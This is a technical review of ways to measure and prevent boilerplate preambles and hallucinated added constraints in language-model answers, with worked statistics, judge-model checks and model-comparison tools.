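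These figures don't show that the method can find preambles. Kainan and Zychlinski labeled each chat's type based on the user's message, not the model's reply. The replies "Paris" and "Great question! The capital is Paris" would both count as ordinary conversation, so a classifier could be 100% accurate without telling them apart.

The errors also show why stopping early is risky. Some ordinary requests landed close to the refusals, mostly because the dataset had lost part of the prompt. One was "Translate the sentence below into Japanese" with no sentence below. The right response is to point out the missing sentence, and a program that stopped all apparent refusals would suppress that response.

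To detect preambles, researchers could label real answers by whether they have one and train the same kind of classifier on those labels. A related experiment suggests that this may be hard for openings less distinctive than "Sure". In *Beyond Truncation*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) built a filter that hides redundant sentences, then tried to predict its decisions from the first few tokens of each sentence. At best, the full filter would have hidden 43% of the sentences that this shortcut selected.

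### A proposed comparison with the base model

The token comparisons by Lin and colleagues suggest another detector, which is a proposal here and not a tested method. Stock openings are much more probable under a tuned model than under its base model. For the first token $y_1$ of an answer to the prompt $x$, the score would be

$$s = \log p_{\text{tuned}}(y_1 \mid x) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y_1 \mid x)$$

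In the invented example about the capital of France, "Sure" had a probability of 0.9 under the tuned model and 0.002 under the base model, so its score is about 6.1. "Paris" had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, so its score is about −1.6. A researcher would compute the score for a few hundred outputs, label the same outputs by hand, and choose the threshold that best separates those with a preamble from those without.

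The score should use the first token or the highest value among the first few, not their average. After "Sure", the base model also assigns high probability to the rest of the phrase, so averaging would hide the difference.

Fine-tuning also makes good openings, such as clarifying questions and direct answers, more probable. Showing the base model a few sample answers without preambles would reduce this problem. The method also needs the probabilities of both models, so it can't be used on most commercial assistants.

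### Judge models

A judge model receives the prompt and the answer, and returns a label. It can recognise preambles that are not on any phrase list, in any language it reads well. Briakou and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro as their judge, with a separate yes-or-no prompt for each behaviour they studied. They combined the labels for two of these behaviours, giving multiple translations and adding comments, into a single figure for commentary.

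For preambles, the judge would need a narrower question, because a comment can also come after the translation or inside it. In one Chinese translation, Command R+ inserted a translator's note about Cerberus in the middle of a sentence. The prompt should also explain that a clarifying question or the correction of a false premise is not a preamble. If the judge also had to copy the preamble word for word, a program could check that the quoted text is at the start of the answer.

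In Briakou and colleagues' manual check, precision was about 90%, meaning that about 90% of the flagged outputs really showed the behaviour. They reached this without refining the prompts. They do not report recall, the share of all such outputs that the judge flagged, which would have required reading a sample of the unflagged outputs as well. The judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was also one of the eight models tested, and it is unknown whether it judged its own translations differently from those of the other models.

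### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose 80 of 1,000 outputs begin with a preamble, and the detector has 90% precision and 67.5% recall.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble | 54 | 26 | 80 |
| No preamble | 6 | 914 | 920 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The detector flags 60 outputs, so the uncorrected rate is 6%. Multiplying by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the missed cases:

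$$6\% \times \frac{0.9}{0.675} = 8\%$$

If the researcher knew only the precision, they couldn't calculate the true rate from the 60 flags. It would be 6% if recall were 90%, but 12% if recall were 45%. The published precision of the translation labels therefore isn't enough to correct their counts.

The researcher can estimate the number of missed preambles by reading a random sample of the unflagged outputs. Since 26 of the 940 unflagged outputs have a preamble, a sample of 200 would contain five or six on average. The estimate of the total would typically be off by about 10 outputs, which puts the rate at roughly 7% to 9%.

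Precision also changes with the rate of preambles, so a figure from one model may not apply to another. In this example the detector wrongly flags 6 of 920 clean outputs, a false-alarm rate $f$ of 0.65%. If another model wrote preambles in only 1% of its outputs and the detector worked equally well on it, the detector would flag about 13 outputs in 1,000, and only half of them would be real. A correction that uses the false-alarm rate still works:

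$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{flagged rate} - f}{\text{recall} - f} \approx \frac{1.32\% - 0.65\%}{67.5\% - 0.65\%} \approx 1\%$$

When the judge flagged only a few outputs from GPT-4 and Aya23, Briakou and colleagues treated these as detection errors and concluded that the two models showed no such behaviour. That is plausible, but the judge's 90% precision does not prove it, because precision doesn't measure how often the judge flags a clean translation.

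### Asking for the answer and nothing else

The simplest way to prevent preambles is to ask the model not to write them. This worked quite well in the translation study but less well in the question-answering tests by Fischer and colleagues, where Llama models still added courtesies and sometimes imitated the markers that end an instruction.

Asking for a shorter answer may remove more than the preamble. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* tested 12 models on five datasets and found that they often added redundant or extra information to the minimal answer. Prompts that targeted length and content saved significant energy. But when Alyosify and colleagues told three open models to "Be concise", the answers became 36% to 50% shorter because the models wrote different answers with less content, not because they cut repetition. An instruction to skip the preamble also made answers less thorough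 in the study by Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, although the cause is unclear.

Developers who instruct a model to omit preambles should compare the content of its answers with and without the instruction. If they only counted preambles, an instruction that also removed half of a useful explanation would look successful.

### Fixed output formats

A stricter method is to make the model write in a format with no room for a preamble. In grammar-constrained decoding, a program blocks every next token that would break the format:

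$$p_{\text{constrained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \propto p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \cdot \mathbf{1}\left[y_t \text{ is valid}\right]$$

The last factor is 1 for a valid token and 0 for any other. If the output must be a JSON object, it has to start with a curly bracket, so the model cannot start with "Sure". It can still write "Sure, it is Paris" in the answer field, where the grammar accepts any text.

Asking for a specific format can also make answers worse. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked ten models to answer mathematics, science and logic problems in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. For the six open models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6.

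*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for three open models. Asking for JSON had effects on accuracy ranging from a 3.4-point loss to a 5.7-point gain. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3 8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

The choice of models explains part of the disagreement. Lee and colleagues did not test Llama 3.1 8B, which had by far the largest loss. Both studies tested Qwen3 8B, but in *The Format Tax*, asking this model for JSON lowered its scores by 7.6 to 9.1 points, depending on the test, and enforcing the format lowered them by another 2.1 to 6.5. The tasks and prompts must therefore matter too, so developers need to measure the loss for their own model and task.

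Much of the loss seems to occur because the format leaves the model less room to reason. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard mathematics problems.

| Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Free text with reasoning | 60% |
| Any valid JSON | 51% |
| JSON that follows a long description in the prompt | 34% |
| A forced function call | 10% |

Free text and simple JSON did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In a forced function call, the model must fill in a software function's inputs, and in practice it did so without writing any reasoning first.

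Some newer commercial models avoid most of this loss. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano were slightly more accurate on average when the prompt asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano still lost an average of 15.9 points when the format was enforced, almost entirely in formats other than JSON.

For models that do lose accuracy, letting the model answer freely and then asking it to reformat the answer recovers most of the loss. On writing tasks, asking Qwen3 32B for LaTeX directly lowered its quality score by 6.8 points, compared with 0.5 when it wrote the text first and then converted it. The two-step method requires a second call to the model, and the developer must still check that this call does not copy the preamble into the final answer.

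A pair of tags around the answer is a lighter format. A program keeps only the text between the tags, so the model can write anything outside them. *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* (2024) describes a pipeline that first used string rules to remove labels such as "Toddler-friendly paraphrase:". New prompts then asked for tags, so the program only had to extract the contents of the first pair, which the paper calls "much simpler and more efficient". The paper's description of this step includes no measurement of how the tags affected text quality.

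### Stripping text afterwards

Deleting a preamble after the model has finished cannot change how the model reasoned, so it avoids the loss of accuracy that requiring an output format can cause. It saves the reader time but doesn't reduce the compute used to generate the text. The main risk is deleting something the reader needs.

Alyosify and colleagues measured this risk with a filter for redundant sentences anywhere in an answer. The filter hid a sentence if a second model judged that the text already shown implied it. On 670 public prompts, it beat simply cutting off the end of the answer on every automatic measure. But when the researchers read 936 of the deletions, they found that 59% had harmed the answer.

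Preambles often restate the question, but a full-sentence answer also repeats most of it, so the filter can mistake an answer for a preamble. It deleted "The chemical symbol for sodium is Na" as a restatement, although that sentence was the answer. Of the deletions it made for this reason, 84% were harmful.

Raising the filter's confidence threshold from 50% to 99% made it delete much less, but about 60% of the remaining deletions were still harmful. A second version worked better. It no longer removed apparent restatements of the question, ignored very short sentences, and compared list items only with each other. On new prompts, 37 of its 363 deletions, or about 10%, were harmful.

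A judge model, Phi-3.5-mini, also missed most of these errors, rating about nine in ten of the harmful deletions as recoverable from the remaining text. Anyone who strips preambles automatically should therefore read a sample of the deletions rather than rely on another model to approve them.

Even a useless preamble can contain information about the answer. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* reports that 14 models padded some of their answers, for instance by repeating the question, and that these answers had higher uncertainty. Verbose and concise answers also differed greatly in performance. Stripping a repeated question would therefore make an uncertain answer look confident.

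The safest approach is to show the stripped answer and store the original. Milička and colleagues publish their texts both with and without preambles, because preambles interfere with research on keywords and style but are evidence for anyone who studies how chat models behave. A company that keeps the originals can also check later whether a deleted opening contained a price limit or a changed currency.

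## How to detect added conditions automatically

An answer may follow a hallucinated constraint without stating it, so a checker has to compare the conditions in the prompt, $C(q)$, with the conditions that the answer follows, $\hat{C}(q)$. Most existing tools do only part of this comparison, often because their developers wanted to find ignored conditions rather than added ones.

### Comparing two lists of conditions

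The general procedure has five steps:

1. List the conditions in the prompt, including any system message.
2. List the conditions that the answer states or obeys.
3. Match the two lists and set aside every condition that is in both.
4. Remove conditions that the prompt implies, and acceptable defaults.
5. Have a person review the rest.

Suppose a user writes, "Suggest three places for a weekend trip from Berlin in October." The model answers, "With children, I would pick Leipzig for the zoo, Dresden for the transport museum and Potsdam for the film park. All three have plenty to do indoors if it rains, and the train takes about two hours or less."

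| Condition in the answer | In the prompt? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three places | Yes | Match |
| Starts in Berlin | Yes | Match |
| Fits into a weekend | Yes | Match |
| Indoor activities | No | Removed: inference from October |
| Short journey | No | Removed: inference from the weekend |
| Reachable by train | No | Removed: a driver can use the same suggestions |
| All in Germany | No | For review: Szczecin and Poznań in Poland are also close enough |
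| Suitable for children | No | For review: nothing in the prompt supports it |

The reviewer would probably accept the restriction to Germany as a default, although a user who wanted to go abroad might disagree. The condition about children is a hallucinated constraint, because it would make the answer worse for two adults travelling alone.

For the first step, a language model can extract the conditions. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) includes a prompt for this, but it accepts only explicit conditions that a program can verify, such as length, language, format and punctuation, and excludes conditions about topic or quality. A checker that used only this list would omit the user's request about October, so it could report a correct condition as an addition.

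Guo and colleagues automated the second and third steps to build their training data. Nine programs look for surface properties of an answer, such as its length and keywords, and a language model proposes conditions of other types, such as style. A filter then removes any proposed condition that the answer doesn't meet. A model compares the remaining conditions with the original prompt to find those that the prompt lacks. The model calls for proposing and filtering conditions cost roughly $70 for about 30,000 examples.

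Such a pipeline's output is too long to use as a list of faults. Guo and colleagues' finished prompts contain 13.4 conditions on average, and many describe properties that every answer has, such as length. The fourth step therefore has to remove most of the conditions. A judge model can do this by identifying any words in the prompt that support each condition and assessing whether the answer would be worse for a user who fits the prompt but not the condition. If the judge has to quote the supporting words, a program can check that they appear in the prompt.

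### What CONSTRAINT SCORE measures

CONSTRAINT SCORE, the metric that Hao and colleagues designed for intent hallucination, begins with the prompt's conditions but never lists the answer's. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o checks whether the prompt supplies everything the task needs. If an article is missing, for example, it stops and asks for it.
2. It identifies the subject, action and context of the request.
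3. It splits the request into single conditions and sorts them into three groups. Locations, times, subjects and actions are mandatory, with a weight of 3. Qualifiers and quantities are important, with a weight of 2. Everything else, such as an exclusion, is optional, with a weight of 1.
4. With a second prompt, it judges whether the answer $y$ meets each condition $c$, and sets $S(c, y)$ to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

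The score is the weighted share of conditions met, on a scale from 0 to 10:

$$\text{CS}(q, y) = 10 \times \frac{\sum_{g} \alpha_g \sum_{c \in C_g(q)} S(c, y)}{\sum_{g} \alpha_g\, |C_g(q)|}$$

Here $g$ indexes the three groups, $C_g(q)$ is the set of conditions in a group, and $\alpha_g$ is the group's weight. Hao and colleagues treat a score of 9 or more as strong adherence and only a 10 as perfect.

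The Berlin request has five mandatory conditions (suggest, places for a trip, from Berlin, a weekend, October) and one important condition (three places). The total weight is $5 \times 3 + 2 = 17$. The answer about travelling with children meets all six conditions, so it scores $10 \times 17/17 = 10$. A second answer that names only two places, both suitable for any traveller, scores $10 \times 15/17 \approx 8.8$.

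The metric gives the first answer a perfect score because both sums run only over conditions in the prompt. "Suitable for children" is not one of them, so it can't lower the score. The check for missing material in step 1 can detect that a user forgot to attach an article, but it doesn't detect a condition the answer adds when the prompt is complete.

Hao and colleagues compared CONSTRAINT SCORE with human scores on 1,000 answers. Its mean squared error was 0.50, against 4.72 for a judge model that gave each answer a single overall mark. On average, CONSTRAINT SCORE was 0.47 points above the human score, and the single-mark judge was 0.73 points below it. In a separate check on 500 examples, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3 as the judge left the ranking of the tested models nearly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.93.

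This validation doesn't cover added conditions. All 1,000 answers came from the tasks about ignored requirements, not from those with a missing text, where models often invented one. The human raters also calculated their scores from the same list of prompt conditions. Their agreement with the metric shows that GPT-4o applies the method much as people do, but people using this method would also give the Berlin answer a 10. The simple judge, by contrast, was told to check whether the response introduced anything that was not in the query, so it might have done better than CONSTRAINT SCORE on a sample with many additions.

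A second number could fill this gap. Let $C^{+}(q)$ be the prompt's conditions together with the ones it implies and the acceptable defaults. The share of the answer's conditions that have no such basis is

$$A(q, y) = \frac{|\hat{C}(q) \setminus C^{+}(q)|}{|\hat{C}(q)|}$$

If the reviewer accepts the restriction to Germany in the Berlin example, one of the eight conditions is unsupported, so $A = 12.5\%$. An answer should have a high CONSTRAINT SCORE and a low $A$.

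### The PRISM rubric

*PRISM*, the paper on recovering a model's instructions from its internal activity, uses a similar pair of measures. Its tool records the activity in one layer of Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of an answer and converts it into a bullet list of the instructions the model seems to have received. Coverage is the share of the real instructions that are on the list, and the hallucination rate is the share of listed instructions with no support. On 1,000 test prompts, coverage was 76.7% and the hallucination rate was 2.0%.

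The 2.0% figure depends on the lenient rubric described earlier, which accepts a claimed constraint if the instructions, the prompt or the response contain any constraint of the same type. A wrong value, such as the wrong word limit, therefore affects only coverage, where the instruction earns at most half credit. The researchers chose this rule to avoid counting one mistake twice.

That is reasonable when the two measures appear together, but a checker that used only the hallucination rule would not flag the children in the Berlin answer, because the response mentions them. A developer who wanted to judge answers would have to compare values as well as types, and remove the response from the list of sources.

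People also find it harder to agree on additions than on omissions. Two annotators reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.823 on whether a report covered each real instruction, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. On whether a claim was hallucinated, they reached only 0.532 at first, then 0.746 on a new set with clarified rules. The judge model's agreement with the final human labels rose from 0.441 to 0.705 after a similar revision to its prompt. The paper describes the revised prompt as stricter about changes of scope, but the printed version excuses a wrong scope, so the instructions themselves may cause part of the remaining disagreement.

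*PRISM* also indicates how much a checker can learn from an answer's text. GPT-5.5, which saw only the responses, recovered 91.9% of the instructions in ordinary single-task prompts but only 44.4% in prompts that set a role, style, format or topic. With access to internal activity, the tool recovered 97.7% and 76.1%. A list of conditions drawn from the text alone is therefore likely to be incomplete. Internal activity may help, but the study's reference lists contain only instructions from the prompts, so the results don't measure how well the tool finds conditions the model invented.

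### Exact checks on formal tasks

If a task states all its constraints in a fixed form, a program can replace the judge model for most of the work:

1. Search the answer and any visible reasoning for claimed constraints, such as "5 and 7 are joined".
2. Compare each claim with the constraints in the prompt.
3. If the answer is wrong, add the invented constraint to the original problem, solve it again with an ordinary algorithm, and see whether the answer would now be right.

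Heyman and Zylberberg used this method to find edges that models had invented in graph-colouring problems. People still have to check the claims the program finds, because a phrase such as "suppose 5 and 7 were joined" looks like a claim but isn't one.

The third step is a counterfactual test, which gives stronger evidence when an invented constraint would rarely pass by chance. In the 21-edge graph that Heyman and Zylberberg print, seven pairs of vertices have no edge. Only two of the missing edges, (5,7) and (2,4), would make the graph impossible to colour with four colours, because adding either one would leave five vertices all connected to one another. An edge invented at random would therefore pass the test $2/7 \approx 29\%$ of the time.

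Of DeepSeek-R1's 39 false claims of impossibility in the Math wording, 33 passed the test. If each claim had a 2/7 chance of passing by luck, only about 11 would have passed. Researchers can calculate the actual chance for each graph by adding every missing edge in turn. They should also consider that models invent some edges more often than others, since an edge they invent often may make many graphs impossible.

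The same approach works for database queries. A program can read the conditions in the WHERE clause, use a judge model to match them with the question, and delete any that have no match. Suppose a query for customers in Berlin also filters for active accounts. If removing that filter raises the count from 412 to 530, the added condition changed the result. If the count stays the same, the condition may still matter when the data change.

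For optimisation models, a checker should remove each unmatched constraint and solve the problem again with several sets of prices and quantities. One set is not enough here either, as the bakery example showed.

### Sampling for silent constraints

A single answer is weak evidence that a model has silently added a constraint. If a prompt asks for three cities, for example, any three will have something in common. A tester can instead collect many answers to the same prompt and look for features that nearly all of them share but that the prompt doesn't require.

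Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained such a constraint into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The model wrote recipes for 900 dishes, and a program replaced all garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar with fixed substitutes. Agarwal then fine-tuned the model on the edited recipes with LoRA, using prompts that did not mention the constraint. When asked which ingredients it would use for 100 new dishes, the original model avoided all five replaced ingredients for 4% of them, while the fine-tuned model did so for 89.7%, averaged over three training runs.

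This is direct evidence that supervised fine-tuning can teach an unstated constraint, even one less obvious than answering in Spanish. However, every training recipe followed the ban, whereas in a real dataset, probably only some of the answers would follow a given hidden condition.

A single recipe without butter would not look suspicious, but the comparison over 100 dishes leaves little doubt that the models differ. McNemar's test suits paired results and uses only the dishes on which the two models differ. If 86 dishes changed from breaking the ban to obeying it and none changed the other way, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance would be $2 \times 0.5^{86}$, or about $3 \times 10^{-26}$.

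Asking the model about its rules was much less effective. When Agarwal asked which ingredients it would avoid, the fine-tuned model's answers included an average of 0.16 of the five banned ingredients. The original model, which had no ban, averaged 0.48. Adding 20 training examples that listed the banned ingredients did not help.

Agarwal argues that the model could still access the information, because it predicted its own use of ingredients with 87.8% accuracy. But the model left out garlic only 19% of the time in the data for that test, while the model with the planted ban avoids all five ingredients for about 90% of dishes. The result may therefore not apply to the model with the ban.

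Deciding which features to count is harder when the tester doesn't know what to look for. Participants in the *Beyond One Output* (2026) study had no shared way to measure how much a set of texts varies. One participant had asked a model for stories about a boy and his pet. The plots differed, but the boy was always Joe and the dog was always Fido, and the participant was unsure whether to call the stories similar. The answer depends on whether the tester counts plots or names.

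### A worked significance test

Suppose a model answers the Berlin request 20 times, and in 18 of the answers all three places are in Germany. The model may have silently added a constraint, or the best suggestions may happen to be in Germany. The tester adds the sentence "Places in neighbouring countries are fine too" and collects 20 more answers. Only nine of these stay within Germany.

| | All in Germany | At least one abroad | Total |
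|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Prompt with the added sentence | 9 | 11 | 20 |
| Total | 27 | 13 | 40 |

If the added sentence made no difference, chance alone would decide how the 27 all-German answers fell between the two prompts. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as this one:

$$p = 2 \sum_{k=18}^{20} \frac{\binom{27}{k}\binom{13}{20-k}}{\binom{40}{20}} \approx 0.006$$

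This would be convincing if the tester had chosen the feature in advance. But a tester who checks 20 features, such as price, distance and suitability for children, should expect one of them to fall below the usual limit of 0.05 by luck. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the expected share of false discoveries by setting a stricter limit. It sorts the $m$ values of $p$ from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

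$$p_{(k)} \le 0.05 \times \frac{k}{m}$$

and accepts the $k$ smallest. If only one of the 20 features shows a strong effect, its $p$ has to be at most 0.0025, so 0.006 is not enough. With 40 answers to each prompt and the same proportions, $p$ would fall to about 0.00003, which passes easily.

The added sentence permits going abroad but also suggests it, so some of the change in the answers may be a response to the suggestion. If the answers had not changed, the feature could still be a constraint that the model applies despite the permission.

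Comparing a response with a reference set can reveal added conditions without hinting at them. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a prompt for comparing one model's response with those of several other models to find traits that only the first has or that all the others share. If the other models often suggest Polish cities and the first never does, the task does not explain the restriction. However, different models often share defaults, so answers written by people would be a better reference where available.

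### Working back from the answer to the prompt

Another way to look for an added condition is to reconstruct a prompt that might have produced the answer. In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) train a model to predict text backwards, using text generated by the target model with its tokens in reverse order. The trained model can then start from an answer and generate a prompt that might have come before it. It can produce several candidate prompts from a single answer, whereas an earlier method needs about 64 answers to the same prompt.

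A checker could compare these candidate prompts with the real one. If most of them mentioned children and the real prompt didn't, the answer would be worth checking. Suhail and colleagues do not test this use. Their method looks for a prompt that would produce a similar response, which may not be the original because many prompts can lead to the same answer. Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) write in *GPT, But Backwards* that no existing method can reliably recover a prompt from the output text alone.

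A checker already has the prompt, so it only needs to infer the condition that the response follows but the prompt doesn't contain. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), an auditing model receives both the prompt and the response. It proposes short instructions that could have caused the response, starting with the most plausible.

This is close to what a checker for hallucinated constraints needs, but two of the auditor's rules would have to change. Its guesses currently must describe how the model responds, not what it says, and must avoid words closely related to the topic. Both rules suit a search for a secret instruction about style, but they would discourage a guess such as "choose places for families" about a travel answer.

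### Comparing models at scale

To find conditions that fine-tuning added, researchers can compare many answers from the models before and after it. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, built a tool for such comparisons. It works in four steps:

1. Both models answer the same prompts, which the tool sorts into groups by topic.
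2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the two models.
3. A second language model receives this description and new answers without knowing which model wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one model or the other.
4. A Mann–Whitney U test checks whether the scores separate the two models, and the Benjamini–Hochberg method corrects for the number of descriptions.

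Because the tool tests each description on answers to different prompts, it can't count a coincidence in the first set as confirmation.

In a trial with 36 personalities, the two models were identical except that one had an extra instruction to adopt a personality. The tool identified the personality in every run, and on average in 65% of the groups of prompts about other traits. It also reported few differences when the models differed little. For a model trained to forget Harry Potter, it confirmed none of the 135 differences proposed from prompts about personality and values, and about 10 of the 50 proposed from prompts that asked the models to complete factual texts. Generating and testing one description cost around $0.09.

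Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, show what such comparisons can miss. They applied two methods to answers to 1,000 real user prompts. One used a language model to describe the differences, and the other compared features of a reader model's internal activity. Both detected that a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables than the stable version. A search for table formatting confirmed this, finding tables in 13.9% of the preview version's answers and 0.7% of the stable version's.

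But both methods missed the assumption that the user was a woman, which other researchers had fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B to make. The methods compared the fine-tuned model with the original and reported only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers. Kempf and colleagues later found that few of the 1,000 prompts could reveal the assumption, and that even on those it appeared rarely and inconsistently.

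A tester who suspects that a model is making an assumption therefore needs prompts whose answers would change under that assumption. To detect an assumed budget, for example, the tester could ask about hotels rather than capital cities. An auditing agent can choose such prompts as it goes. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent that studies two models' answers over at most 10 turns. It must then either give evidence for a difference it has validated or report that it found none.

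### Why most alarms can be false

If hallucinated constraints are rare, even an accurate checker will mostly flag answers that have none. Suppose 1% of 10,000 answers contain one, and the checker finds 80% of them. It wrongly rejects only 1% of legitimate conditions, but a typical answer has five conditions that match nothing in the prompt, and each is another chance to make a mistake. If the mistakes are independent, the probability of a false alarm for a clean answer is

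$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated constraint | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No hallucinated constraint | 485 | 9,415 | 9,900 |
| Total | 565 | 9,435 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 565 alarms, or 14%, are real. The correction used for preamble rates would recover the true rate of 1%, but it would not show which alarms are real.

Small differences between judges also matter at such low rates. In *PRISM*, both judge models agreed fairly well with people about hallucinated claims (kappa of 0.705 and 0.760), but on the same reports one found a hallucination rate of 2.0% and the other 5.1%. The gap of 3.1 percentage points is three times the true rate in this example.

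A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it also keeps 80% of the real cases and only 4.9% of the false alarms, 64 real cases and about 24 false alarms remain, so 73% of the remaining flags are correct. However, the two checks together miss 36 of the 100 hallucinated constraints. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely if both are similar judge models.

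Choosing prompts that often produce hallucinated constraints also increases the share of alarms that are real. If 20% of the answers contain one, the first check alone raises 1,600 real alarms and about 390 false ones, so about 80% are real.

The best second check uses a different kind of evidence from the first. For the Berlin answer, the tester could add "We are two adults" to the prompt and sample new answers. If the zoo and the film park disappear from most of them, the original suggestions probably depended on the assumption about children. This check requires generating several new answers for each one tested, which is practical for the 565 flagged answers but would take far more computation for all 10,000.
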